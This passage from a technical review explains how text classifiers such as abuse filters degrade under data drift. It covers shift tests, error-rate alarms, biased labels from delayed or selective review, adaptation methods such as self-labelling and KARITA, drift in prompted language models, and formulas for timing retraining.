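| Classifier's decisions | Chi-squared | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Raw pixels | KS, Bonferroni | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Compressed images (untrained autoencoder) | MMD | 0.43 | 0.61 | – |
| Old and new images | Domain classifier | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The tests worked best on the scores that the classifier already produces, so running them takes little extra computation. But label drift was hard to detect even with those scores. When the researchers removed some or all examples of one label, the test detected the change 40% of the time with 1,000 images and 70% of the time with 10,000. They left text for future work, so the ranking of the tests may not hold for text classifiers.

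In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) applied a KS test to the scores of four classifiers that detect harmful prompts to language models. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample. In 86.8% of 800 simulated streams, which covered five types of shift, it raised an alarm at or after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the shift. With windows of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

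This result is less impressive than it sounds because the reference prompts were benign and most of the later ones were harmful. Under the label shift assumption, the KS distance between two large samples of scores is the change in prevalence multiplied by the largest difference between recall and false positive rate at any threshold. If that difference is 0.70, a rise in harmful prompts from 0% to 100% gives a distance of 0.70, while a fall from 20% to 5% gives only 0.105. With 100 posts per sample, the distance must reach about 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level, by the usual formula 1.36√(2/n). A distance of 0.105 is significant only with about 340 posts per sample.

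Leong acknowledges that the experiment measures how well the monitor detects a change in the distribution of scores, not a loss of accuracy. False alarms were 5.4 times as frequent on varied traffic unless the alarm threshold was set using similarly varied traffic.

### Why a significant change may be harmless

With enough data, almost any difference is statistically significant. For two samples of 100,000 posts, the KS threshold is about 0.006, so a shift of less than one percentage point in the scores is statistically significant. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, which people usually treat as random samples of the same handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right, which made no practical difference to the classifier.

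Text often changes in ways that don't harm a classifier. A newspaper's comments change when a new story breaks, but a comment filter may handle the new topic as well as the old one. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, text distances were only weakly linked to accuracy, which is a good reason not to retrain a classifier every time a test finds a statistically significant change in the text.

A change can also harm a classifier without altering its inputs. If moderators become more tolerant, the filter still gives the same posts the same scores, but many of its decisions are now wrong. No test on texts or scores can detect this kind of concept drift.

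Updating the language model that produces a classifier's embeddings can change those embeddings even when the texts stay the same. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) studies this problem in safety classifiers. Before concluding that the texts have drifted, an operator should rerun a fixed set of old posts and check that their scores haven't changed.

To find out whether a change matters, Rabanser and colleagues propose labelling the documents that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new period, then measuring the original classifier's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this separated harmful from harmless shifts with labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. I would not use the result to estimate overall accuracy on text, though, because the most unusual posts may be much harder to classify than typical ones.

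### Alarms on the error rate

Once labels arrive, even late, an operator can monitor the classifier's errors directly. *Detecting Domain Shifts in Myoelectric Activations* (2025), a study of muscle signals, describes two widely used detectors. DDM (Drift Detection Method) tracks a classifier's running error rate and raises an alarm when the rate climbs about three standard errors above its lowest level so far. ADWIN (Adaptive Windowing) keeps a variable-length window of recent results. When the averages of the older and newer parts clearly differ, it drops the older part and signals a change.

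Label drift alone can trigger both DDM and ADWIN because it can change the error rate. If abuse rises from 20% to 50% of posts, the abuse filter's error rate goes from 12% to 15%. After 10,000 labelled posts, the standard error is about 0.3 points, so DDM would raise an alarm at roughly 13%. If abuse falls to 5% instead, the error rate drops to 10.5%. DDM would not raise an alarm, but ADWIN could, since it detects both increases and decreases.

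Monitoring recall and specificity separately avoids these alarms, but repeated checks cause false alarms. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run on independent data every week, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Prati and de Faria found that a standard threshold for a single check gave a false alarm in 8% to 68% of simulated runs without drift. They therefore simulated stable streams and chose the threshold that limited false alarms to 5% of runs. With that threshold, their detector caught a sudden 20-point drop in specificity 86% of the time and an equal drop in recall 53% of the time.

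Operators can apply the same idea to predictions, which need no labels. *LLM-as-classifier* (2025) proposes control charts that track each label's share of the output and trigger an alert when a share leaves its limits. With the customary limits of three standard errors and 1,000 posts a day, a filter that normally flags 24% of posts would trigger an alert if it flagged less than 19.9% or more than 28.1%. The post-election rate of 13.5% is far outside those limits. The alert doesn't show whether abuse became rarer or the filter began to miss it, so the next step is to label some posts.

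### Late and selective labels

A delay that is the same for all documents makes measured performance out of date but doesn't otherwise bias it. Other biases arise when the delay or the choice of documents depends on the label or on the classifier's decision. Suppose moderators review all 135 posts that the filter flagged after the election, and none of the other 865. They find 40 abusive posts, all of which the filter caught, so its measured recall is 100%. But the filter missed ten other abusive posts, so its true recall is 80%.

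Reviewing a random tenth of the unflagged posts helps only if the calculation accounts for the sampling. On average, the moderators will find one of the ten missed posts. Pooling the labels then gives an estimated recall of 40/41, or 98%. Counting each sampled unflagged post ten times gives 40/50, or 80%. The second method, called inverse-propensity weighting, is noisy when the sample contains few missed posts. The sample has about a 35% chance of containing none, which would give an estimate of 100%, and a sample with two would give 67%.

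Prati and de Faria propose estimating the confusion matrix from the classifier's scores until labels arrive. An unflagged post with a calibrated score of 0.20 counts as 0.2 of a false negative and 0.8 of a true negative. A flagged post with a score of 0.60 counts as 0.6 of a true positive and 0.4 of a false positive. When a post's label arrives, it replaces these fractions. The error in each cell of the matrix is the sum of the differences between the true labels and the scores used in their place, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the scores are calibrated.

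In simulations of a setting like lending, where labels always arrive for approved cases but for only 10% of flagged ones, recall based on the available labels was 0.434 too low on average, and the interim estimate was 0.013 too high. Inverse-propensity weighting also had little bias, but its results varied more than five times as much.

The results on real data were less consistent. The researchers used card transactions and network traffic, but simulated which labels were missing or late. The table shows the average error compared with having every label immediately.

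| Data | Score | Available labels only | Interim estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud, no delay | Recall | −0.426 | −0.010 |
| Card fraud, average delay of 300 transactions | Recall | −0.416 | −0.140 |
| Network attacks, no delay | Recall | −0.235 | −0.004 |
| Network attacks, no delay | Specificity | +0.036 | −0.074 |
| Network attacks, no delay | Precision | −0.001 | −0.089 |
| Network attacks, no delay | F1 | −0.133 | −0.049 |

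The interim estimate improved recall in all three cases, but for network attacks it worsened specificity and precision. In one run the researchers examined, the calibrated scores of unlabeled flagged cases averaged 0.862, although 96% of those cases were attacks. The method therefore counted too many of them as false positives.

Uncalibrated scores can make the F1 estimate badly wrong. In one run on the fraud data, the estimate was 0.947 when the true value was 0.012. The classifier had flagged nearly all the unlabeled transactions with high confidence, so the estimate counted most of those flags as correct.

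The method is also less reliable when one label takes longer to confirm than the other. In a simulation where positive labels took about 60 steps to arrive and negative ones about 5, recall computed from the available labels was almost unbiased (−0.003), while the interim estimate was 0.055 too high. If labels arrive after the evaluation window closes, the estimate consists entirely of the classifier's own scores.

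Prati and de Faria did not test text, but vocabulary drift is likely to cause the same problem there. Suppose a new insult replaces an old one, and the filter gives posts containing it a score of 0.20 when 60% of them are abusive. The interim estimate then counts only a third of the abuse that the filter misses in those posts. Recalibrating on older labelled posts can't correct this, because none of them contain the new insult. Even with labels for the new posts, a calibration based only on scores treats posts containing the insult like every other post that scored 0.20. A random sample of labelled posts would reveal the missed abuse if it included enough posts with the new insult.

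## What retraining and adaptation restore

The most direct remedy for an outdated classifier is to label recent documents and train it again. Labels cost money and arrive late, so researchers have also tried methods that use only new text, or that make better use of old data. Judging such a method takes three scores on the same recent documents: O for a classifier with old labels, N for one with new labels, and A for the old classifier after adaptation. The method then recovers this share of the loss:

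recovered share = (A − O) / (N − O)

Many papers report A and O but not N, so readers can see that a method helps but not how much of the loss remains.

### New labels and new text

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict words in unlabelled text. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* tests whether further pretraining on recent text can replace recent labels. The researchers continued GPT-2's pretraining on tweets from 2015 or 2020, then fine-tuned it to identify politicians' parties. The table gives macro F1 on tweets from 2020.

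| Further pretraining | 2015 labels | 2020 labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 78.0 |
| Tweets from 2015 | 47.5 | 76.9 |
| Tweets from 2020 | 50.8 | 78.3 |

With 2015 labels, the new text recovered 2.4 of the 29.6 points lost, or about 8%.

Further pretraining did much more for a classifier that sorts scientific terms into types such as "method" and "task". With labels from 1980–99, its score on abstracts from 2010–16 rose from 57.2 to 66.8 after pretraining on papers from 2010–16. But pretraining on papers from 1980–99 raised the score to 66.4, so nearly all of the gain came from pretraining on more scientific writing, whatever its date. With both new labels and new text, the score reached 76.0.

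Röttger and Pierrehumbert made this comparison in their experiment with five political forums. They pretrained BERT further on Reddit news comments from either the test month or all 36 months, and took the labelled comments for fine-tuning from either period too. The table shows the average macro F1 over all 36 test months.

| News comments | 2,000 labels, all months | 2,000 labels, test month | 20,000 labels, all months | 20,000 labels, test month |
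|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.95 | 37.59 | 43.21 | 45.41 |
| All months | 39.11 | 40.19 | 43.84 | 46.02 |
| Test month | 39.01 | 40.38 | 43.81 | 46.12 |

The date of the news comments used for pretraining made no clear difference. With only 2,000 labels, pretraining on these comments added 3.2 points, compared with 1.6 from taking the labels from the right month. With 20,000 labels, pretraining added only 0.6 points, while labels from the right month added 2.2.

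Fresh labels can also make up for a smaller training set. Judging by the paper's results for larger training sets, about 50,000 comments from the whole period would be needed to match 20,000 from the test month. This comparison overstates the practical benefit of fresh labels, because nobody has 20,000 labelled comments from a month still in progress. Classifiers trained on a single month beat those trained on all months by 5.1% in that month, but by only 1.1% in the next.

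Training on news comments could make a name like "Kavanaugh" more predictable, but a model couldn't easily learn from them how each forum would talk about the person named. When Donald Trump fired his secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, in March 2018, a user of one forum expressed sympathy for Tillerson and a user of another was insulting. Röttger and Pierrehumbert expect training on new text to help more when an event concerns only one label, or when the texts span decades.

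Replacing the language model can improve performance more than replacing the labels. In Agarwal and Nenkova's experiments, RoBERTa trained on the oldest labels was far better than GloVe trained on the newest at finding names in 2019 tweets, and matched it on news sections. Upgrading a much older model is therefore probably a better first step than paying for new labels.

### Training on the classifier's own labels

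In self-labelling, the old classifier labels new documents, and a new classifier learns from these together with the old human-labelled documents. Suppose a post contains a familiar insult and a new one. The old classifier flags the post because of the familiar insult, and retraining then links the new insult to abuse. But if the new insult usually appears without a familiar one, the old classifier labels most of the posts containing it harmless, and retraining reinforces the mistake.

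Agarwal and Nenkova compared self-labelling against both new human labels and further pretraining on the new documents. The table shows the average gain in F1 for RoBERTa over a system trained on the oldest labels.

| Method | Names in tweets | Negative reviews | News sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human labels | 1.39 | 2.49 | 5.83 |
| Self-labelling | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.01 |
| Further pretraining | −0.84 | 0.25 | −1.34 |

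Self-labelling recovered 56% of the possible gain for reviews but only 17% for news sections, the task with the most to recover. On names, it beat training on new human labels alone, but the comparison was uneven because the self-labelled system also trained on the old human labels. A system trained on human labels from both periods did better than either.

Liu and colleagues had less success with self-labelling in 2025. On Trustpilot reviews, it raised macro F1 by 3.0 points in French but lowered it by 8.4 in English, 5.7 in German and 3.3 in Danish. They suggest that self-labelling amplifies the original classifier's mistakes on rare ratings, especially where that classifier is weak. This explanation doesn't fit the results well, since the original classifier was almost as weak in French, where self-labelling helped, as in German, and was much stronger in English, where macro F1 fell the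 most.

A more elaborate method updates the wording of old documents and keeps their human labels. Liu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation*, call theirs KARITA. It works in four steps:

1. It selects new documents that the classifier is unsure about, that have unusual embeddings, or that use terms rare in the old collection.
2. For each one, it finds the three most similar old documents.
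3. It replaces terms in those old documents with synonyms from a specialist thesaurus or, for laws and papers, also from a language model.
4. It trains the classifier on the altered documents with their original labels.

If patent lawyers had switched from "screen" to "display", for example, KARITA could produce old patents that contain "display". The table gives macro F1 on the later documents.

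| Collection | Old labels | Self-labelling | KARITA | New labels | Recovered by KARITA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes, 2008–2019 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 52.1 | 65.8 | 46% |
| EU laws, 1958–2016 | 46.8 | 42.0 | 56.2 | 71.7 | 38% |
| Computer science abstracts, 1991–2025 | 34.9 | 34.9 | 49.8 | 65.5 | 49% |

This is a much better result than further pretraining achieved on party affiliation, but more than half of the loss remains. The method also cannot correct for concept drift, because it relies on the old labels still being right.

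### Making better use of old documents

Other methods need no new training documents. One is to discard documents older than some cutoff, but this also removes those whose wording is still typical. Salles and colleagues instead weighted each training document by its distance in time from the document to be classified. They based the weights on how quickly the links between words and subjects changed in each collection.

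In the ACM collection, weighting raised macro F1 from 57.3 to 61.4 for naive Bayes, from 57.4 to 60.2 for Rocchio and from 58.5 to 60.1 for KNN. A variant treated each subject in each year as a separate label, then combined the yearly scores using the weights. This raised KNN to 61.9 but cut naive Bayes to 45.2, perhaps because some of these labels had too few documents. An unweighted SVM scored 59.9 and took 144 seconds, while the best weighted classifiers took about 10 seconds.

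In 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed a mixture of temporal experts, which divides the work among several small networks called experts. The method groups old documents by content into as many clusters as there are time periods. A router sends each new document to the most suitable experts, along with a measure of its distance from the centres of the old clusters. The table compares this method with an unadapted model on Trustpilot reviews.

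| Language | Macro F1, unadapted to adapted | AUC, unadapted to adapted | Macro F1 without the distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 48.9 to 53.3 | 78.6 to 80.8 | 47.6 |
| French | 35.1 to 45.0 | 72.3 to 77.2 | 34.8 |
| German | 34.0 to 46.7 | 75.1 to 76.3 | 44.8 |
| Danish | 49.8 to 52.8 | 82.6 to 82.6 | 48.8 |

The largest gain, in German, probably comes more from better handling of imbalanced ratings than from resistance to drift. The experts gained 10.8 points there even without the distances, which are the method's only information about how new documents differ from old ones. Macro F1 rose by 12.7 points but AUC by just 1.2, so the model ranked reviews only slightly better but made better decisions, probably on rare ratings. German also had the most unequal ratings, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the method suits imbalanced data. The French results are better evidence of adaptation,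 because the whole gain disappeared without the distances. The comparison includes no model trained on new labels, so it is unknown how much of the performance lost to drift the method recovers.

### Resistance to drift or better handling of rare labels?

Chalkidis and Søgaard tried to make classifiers more robust by changing how they learn. Standard training minimises the average error over all documents, so common labels dominate. One of their two best methods, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty for extreme scores:

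loss = standard loss + λ · mean(ŷ²)

Here ŷ is the raw score for a label before conversion to a probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages overconfident predictions of a few common labels at the expense of the rest. The other method, invariant risk minimisation, penalises uneven performance on documents that share a label. Both methods also sample rare labels more often during training.

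On British laws with 69 topics, spectral decoupling helped the rarer topics most. It raised macro F1 from 17.0 to 57.2 for the rarer half of the topics and from 55.7 to 62.2 for the more common half. To see whether the gain reflects resistance to drift, we can compare it with how much the chronological split had lowered the score. The table gives macro F1 for all labels.

| Collection and labels | Standard, random split | Standard, chronological split | Spectral decoupling, chronological split |
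|---|---|---|---|
| UK-LEX, 69 | 45.6 | 36.6 | 59.8 |
| EUR-LEX, 100 | 49.8 | 40.4 | 52.5 |
| BIOASQ, 112 | 48.2 | 47.1 | 53.8 |
| UK-LEX, 18 | 87.5 | 75.3 | 76.8 |
| EUR-LEX, 20 | 76.5 | 64.4 | 68.9 |
| BIOASQ, 16 | 75.9 | 74.9 | 77.2 |

With the larger label sets, spectral decoupling raised scores by more than the chronological split had lowered them, so much of the gain must come from something other than undoing that drop. With 18 topics for British laws, the chronological split lowered scores by 12.2 points, and spectral decoupling recovered only 1.5.

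The methods also helped on a random split of MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records whose dates had been altered to protect patients. Spectral decoupling raised macro F1 from 60.2 to 67.2 with 19 labels and from 10.3 to 16.1 with 184. (These figures assume that the micro and macro headings in the paper's table are swapped, as they seem to be.) Together, the results mostly show better handling of class imbalance. That still helps against label drift, because a rare label may later become common. A direct test of resistance to drift would train models with and without these methods on random and chronological splits, then check whether the methods narrow the performance gap between the splits.

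### Prompted language models

A large language model that classifies from a prompt has no labelled training set to go out of date, but its performance can still decline over time. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested such models on English Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60, while its F1 for other posts stayed at about 0.74. They found similar declines for most models and argue that the models rely too much on older meanings of words. This is surprising for GPT-4o, because its training data ran until October 2023, after the posts were written.

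The published scores point to another cause. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, had an F1 of zero for hateful posts in every year. If it simply called every post harmless, its F1 for harmless posts depends only on the prevalence of hate, π:

F1 for harmless posts = 2(1 − π) / (2 − π)

Its scores of 0.671 in 2017 and 0.828 in 2022 imply that prevalence fell from about 50% to 29%. Once prevalence is known, a model's recall and specificity can be calculated from its two F1 values.

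| Model and year | F1 for hateful posts | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2017 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o, 2022 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| FLAN-T5-xl, 2017 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| FLAN-T5-xl, 2022 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

GPT-4o found about the same share of the hateful posts in both years. If its recall and specificity had stayed at their 2017 levels, the change in prevalence alone would have cut its F1 to 0.63, which accounts for most of the drop. The same calculation gives 0.65 for FLAN-T5-xl, so about half of its loss came from worse recall or specificity. These estimates are rough because they assume the models gave a usable answer for every post.

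Di Bonaventura and colleagues also took 341 sentences and replaced one word in each with a recent coinage or new usage that had the same meaning. GPT-4o changed its label for 9.4% of them, and Perspective API, a dedicated toxicity detector, for 2.9%. Some of these changes may have little to do with new vocabulary, since substituting a familiar synonym can also change the label of a borderline sentence.

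Concept drift affects prompted models too. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes a test of eight large language models on medical questions whose answers had changed as evidence accumulated. The models often gave outdated answers because older literature dominated their training data. An operator who knows about a change can at least describe it in the prompt. If a newspaper decides to tolerate more sarcasm, for example, adding one sentence to the prompt may replace collecting many new labels.

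A prompted model can also change while the task stays the same, because its provider may update it. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026), the accuracy of a tool called Coteach fell from 75% to 50% between two dates. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt brought it back to 75%. With only twelve tasks, each change amounts to three answers.

### How often to retrain

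The best time to retrain depends on what it costs and what mistakes cost. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) combines these in one ratio:

α = c / (eN)

Here c is the cost of retraining, e is the cost of one unit of prediction loss, such as one mistake, and N is the number of predictions per period. Suppose new labels and training cost $2,000, a mistake costs $0.50, and a filter classifies 100,000 posts a month. Then α is 0.04, so retraining pays for itself within a month if it lowers the error rate by 4 percentage points, or within four months if it lowers it by 1 point.

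If the error rate rises steadily by d a month after each retraining, the average extra error over an interval of T months is dT/2, and retraining costs α/T a month. The total is lowest when:

T = √(2α / d)

With α = 0.04 and an error rate that rises by half a percentage point a month (d = 0.005), the best retraining interval is √(0.08 / 0.005), or four months. Only errors that newer training data would prevent should count towards d. The formula assumes steady drift, so it's unreliable when a sudden event changes the vocabulary.

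Retraining takes time as well as money. *When to Retrain* (2026) simulates delays of 3 to 2,050 data-stream steps between the decision to retrain and the new model's deployment. It also limits each stream to 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, so a policy that retrains on false alarms may have none left when the data actually change.

The number of labels needed varies widely by task. *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026), a study of African languages, recommends 400 to 800 labels for sorting news by topic with a simple model, enough to reach 90% to 95% of the model's eventual performance. For sentiment on social media, it recommends thousands. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) measured how many labels a fine-tuned model needs to beat one that has seen no labelled examples of the task. The fine-tuned model needed 100 to 250 labels for hate speech, but 2,500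 to 5,000 for HWU64, a collection of user requests sorted into many categories. Neither result measures recovery from drift, but they suggest that a few hundred new labels could make retraining an abuse filter worthwhile.

Language models could supply some of those labels. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026) proposes a system in which a lightweight classifier handles most pages and sends uncertain ones to a language model, whose answers become new training labels. People label the hardest pages. A retrained classifier replaces the old one only if it does no worse on the most important labels and passes a test on a fixed set of documents kept out of training. These checks guard against bad updates, but the test could reject a better classifier if the correct labels have changed since people annotated the fixed set, so somebody has to keep relabelling that set too.
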